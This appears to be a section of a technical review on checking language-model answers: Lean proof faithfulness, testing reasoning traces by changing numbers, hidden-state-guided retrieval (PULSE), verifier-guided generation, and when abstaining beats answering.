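### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean gives the strongest guarantee, but only about a formal statement, which a model usually has to translate from the question. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a small translation error changes the meaning. One theorem states that a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set K has a maximum, so some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If the translation swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", it states only that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x),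 which is trivially true because x can be y.

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems by answer, translated the answers into Lean with a 7-billion-parameter model and searched for proofs. They found a proof of an answer for only 28% of the problems, and a manual audit found that only about 43% of those proofs were faithful to the question. Others proved something irrelevant or an identity such as X = X.

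An answer may lack a proof because the translation or the search failed, so a missing proof is not evidence that the answer is wrong. It is therefore risky to prefer a rare proved answer to a common unproved one. The leading proved answer was right 96% of the time when proved answers covered most of the samples, but 20% of the time when they covered few. Returning the leading proved answer, and taking a majority vote when there was none, gave 89.1% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the majority vote alone.

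Bourigault and colleagues therefore accept a proved answer only if it has enough support among the samples, and otherwise abstain. They choose the thresholds using problems with known answers and calculate an upper limit on the error rate. With a better translation model, their method accepted an answer for about 48% of the problems, and 98% of those answers were right.

*Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) cuts the number of translation calls to about a fifth. A model lists eight answers in order of its own confidence. The program translates one into a Lean statement, edits the answer in that statement to produce the other seven, and returns the highest-ranked answer whose statement Lean accepts as well formed. It doesn't prove the statement, though, and a statement such as "the average speed is 50 km/h" can be well formed even if it is false.

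### Turning a trace into a testable program

*Detection Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tests a trace without using a known answer or a second model. The experiments use Llama-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, on 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The model solved 27.8% of them on the first attempt.

The first test checks the trace for internal faults, mainly by checking its stated equations and whether it uses the numbers in the question. A classifier trained on the results of these checks reached an AUROC of 0.741. It could not do much better because 67.1% of the failed traces contained no false equation. They carried out a wrong plan correctly, as the 50 km/h trace does. The classifier flagged only 12% of these failures, compared with 18.3% of correct traces.

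The second test treats the trace as a program. It replaces each number from the question with a variable, changes one number and runs the program to predict the new answer. It then asks the model the changed question. Matching answers count in favor of the trace, and differing answers count against it.

In one problem, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The trace multiplies 16 by 3, subtracts 3 and 4, and doubles the result to get $82 instead of $18. At $5 an egg, the trace's program gives $205, but the model answers $450. The mismatch correctly counts against the trace, although the model's new answer is also wrong.

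The test applied to 847 traces. It rejected 81.4% of those with a wrong plan or a misread question, but also 45.5% of the correct ones, largely because the model got most of the changed questions wrong. A match was more informative, since supported traces were right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the whole group.

The test fails when the model repeats its mistake. If the car returned at 12 km/h instead of 40, the shortcut's program would predict 36 km/h. A model that took the shortcut again would also answer 36, and the match would support the trace even though the right answer is 20.

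Neither test led to a significant gain in accuracy. The best policy, which retried flagged questions and used the second test to choose between the two attempts, raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0% (p = 0.09). A retry can repair a wrong answer or damage a right one. If R is the share of flagged wrong answers that it repairs and D the share of flagged right answers that it damages, replacing flagged answers pays only when the share of flags that are correct exceeds

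D / (R + D)

Here R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so the break-even point was 85.9%. The classifier's flags were correct 87.6% of the time. Of 540 retries, 58 repaired an answer and 50 damaged one, for a net gain of eight questions.

Abstaining would make better use of the same flags, because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to correct its work. If the model had skipped the 540 flagged questions, it would have answered the other 779 and got 300 right, or 38.5%, which is still far too low for most purposes.

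### PULSE: choosing when to look something up

A factual error often enters at one step, so looking up every step wastes searches and can add misleading text. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, use hidden states to decide which steps need a source:

1. After each step, PULSE averages the hidden states of the step's tokens at each layer.
2. It measures how far this average moves, and how sharply it turns, between neighbouring layers. It divides both by the total change over the layers it uses, so a high value indicates an indirect path.
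3. A small neural network, trained on 4,348 labelled steps, estimates the probability that the step contains a factual error.
4. If the probability is above a threshold, the program retrieves passages and the model rewrites the step.

On held-out medical exam questions, the network detected faulty steps with an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for entropy. The table averages the results over four medical and biology benchmarks.

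| Model | Retrieval | Accuracy | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 59.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Every step | 69.3% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PULSE | 70.0% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 57.4% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Every step | 70.0% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PULSE | 68.9% | 2.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 72% fewer retrievals matches the Llama results. With Qwen, the reduction is 46%.

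These accuracies probably overstate what a user would gain, because GPT-5.1 wrote the collection of facts after seeing the test questions, their correct answers and the model's reasoning. The researchers filtered out statements that revealed an answer, but the collection still covered exactly what the questions needed. On a benchmark of clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, even retrieving facts at random steps raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.3% to 55.3%. PULSE reached 58.8% with about as many retrievals, so choosing when to retrieve contributed less than half of the gain.

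With public sources, the gains were small or negative. Even well-timed retrieval can't supply a fact that the source lacks. On 500 of the *JAMA* cases, searching a collection of medical textbooks lowered accuracy from 51.4% to 47.6% with PULSE and to 45.4% with retrieval at every step. On 600 other exam questions, a better-matched medical reference raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.5%, a gain of 11 questions, with about one retrieval per question.

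### Guiding generation with an imperfect verifier

Checking finished traces doesn't help if none of them is right. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, published in November, apply a trained verifier while the model is still writing. One model estimates V, the probability that a proposed step is correct. A second estimates Q, the probability that the trace will reach the right answer if it continues from there. The program accepts the step with probability

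(V × Q)^α

and otherwise asks for another. With α = 10, a step with V = 0.99 and Q = 0.95 has a 54% chance of acceptance, while one with V = 0.9 and Q = 0.8 has a 4% chance. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher estimates. It writes five traces this way and takes a majority vote.

Q is included because a correct step can still be useless, for example if it restates the problem. The random acceptance limits the harm from the verifier's errors, since a step with a mistakenly high score is not always selected.

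The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the traces and 7-billion-parameter verifiers to check them, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per question | Computation (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
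| Verifier-guided, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

The token counts are similar, but the guided method needs more than six times as much computation as the majority vote, because the verifiers are much larger than the model they guide. Always keeping the steps with the highest V scored 46.0%, worse than a single trace. On subsets of the olympiad and science questions, Fadeeva and colleagues found that this kind of search became less accurate as its budget grew, which they attribute to maximising noisy scores.

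### Choosing by task

Whether to answer automatically depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and an abstention scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 91% for c = 10.

Ranking alone may suffice when mistakes matter little and the scorer has tested well on similar questions, as with practice problems or drafts that someone will review. When Bourigault and colleagues withheld low-confidence answers without using proofs, answers remained for 89% of the problems, and 97% of those were right. A check can do harm if abstaining is no better than being wrong. In Iyengar's analysis, with one attempt per software issue, discarding patches that a language model rated below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

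A check is worth running every time if it tests the answer directly and takes much less computation than writing a trace. Examples are substituting a solution into an equation, running existing tests on a program, and looking up an office-holder in a current official list. For a question such as who is UN secretary-general, the lookup should come first, because no score can reflect a change that happened after the training data ended.

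Checks that need more resources are better used selectively. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent resolved 72.28% of its tasks when a verifier intervened at 0.47% of steps, and 67.16% when it intervened at every step. On financial questions, *BudgetVerify* (2026) found large gains from the first checks and smaller gains as checking used more resources.

Neither a ranking nor a weak check justifies an automatic answer when a mistake could do serious harm and no reliable source or test is available, as with many medical and legal questions. The worked example's answers are right 86% of the time, below the 91% needed to justify answering when a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reported a similar result for programs checked by imperfect tests. At the same ratio of harm to benefit, the best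 number of attempts was zero for almost every model.
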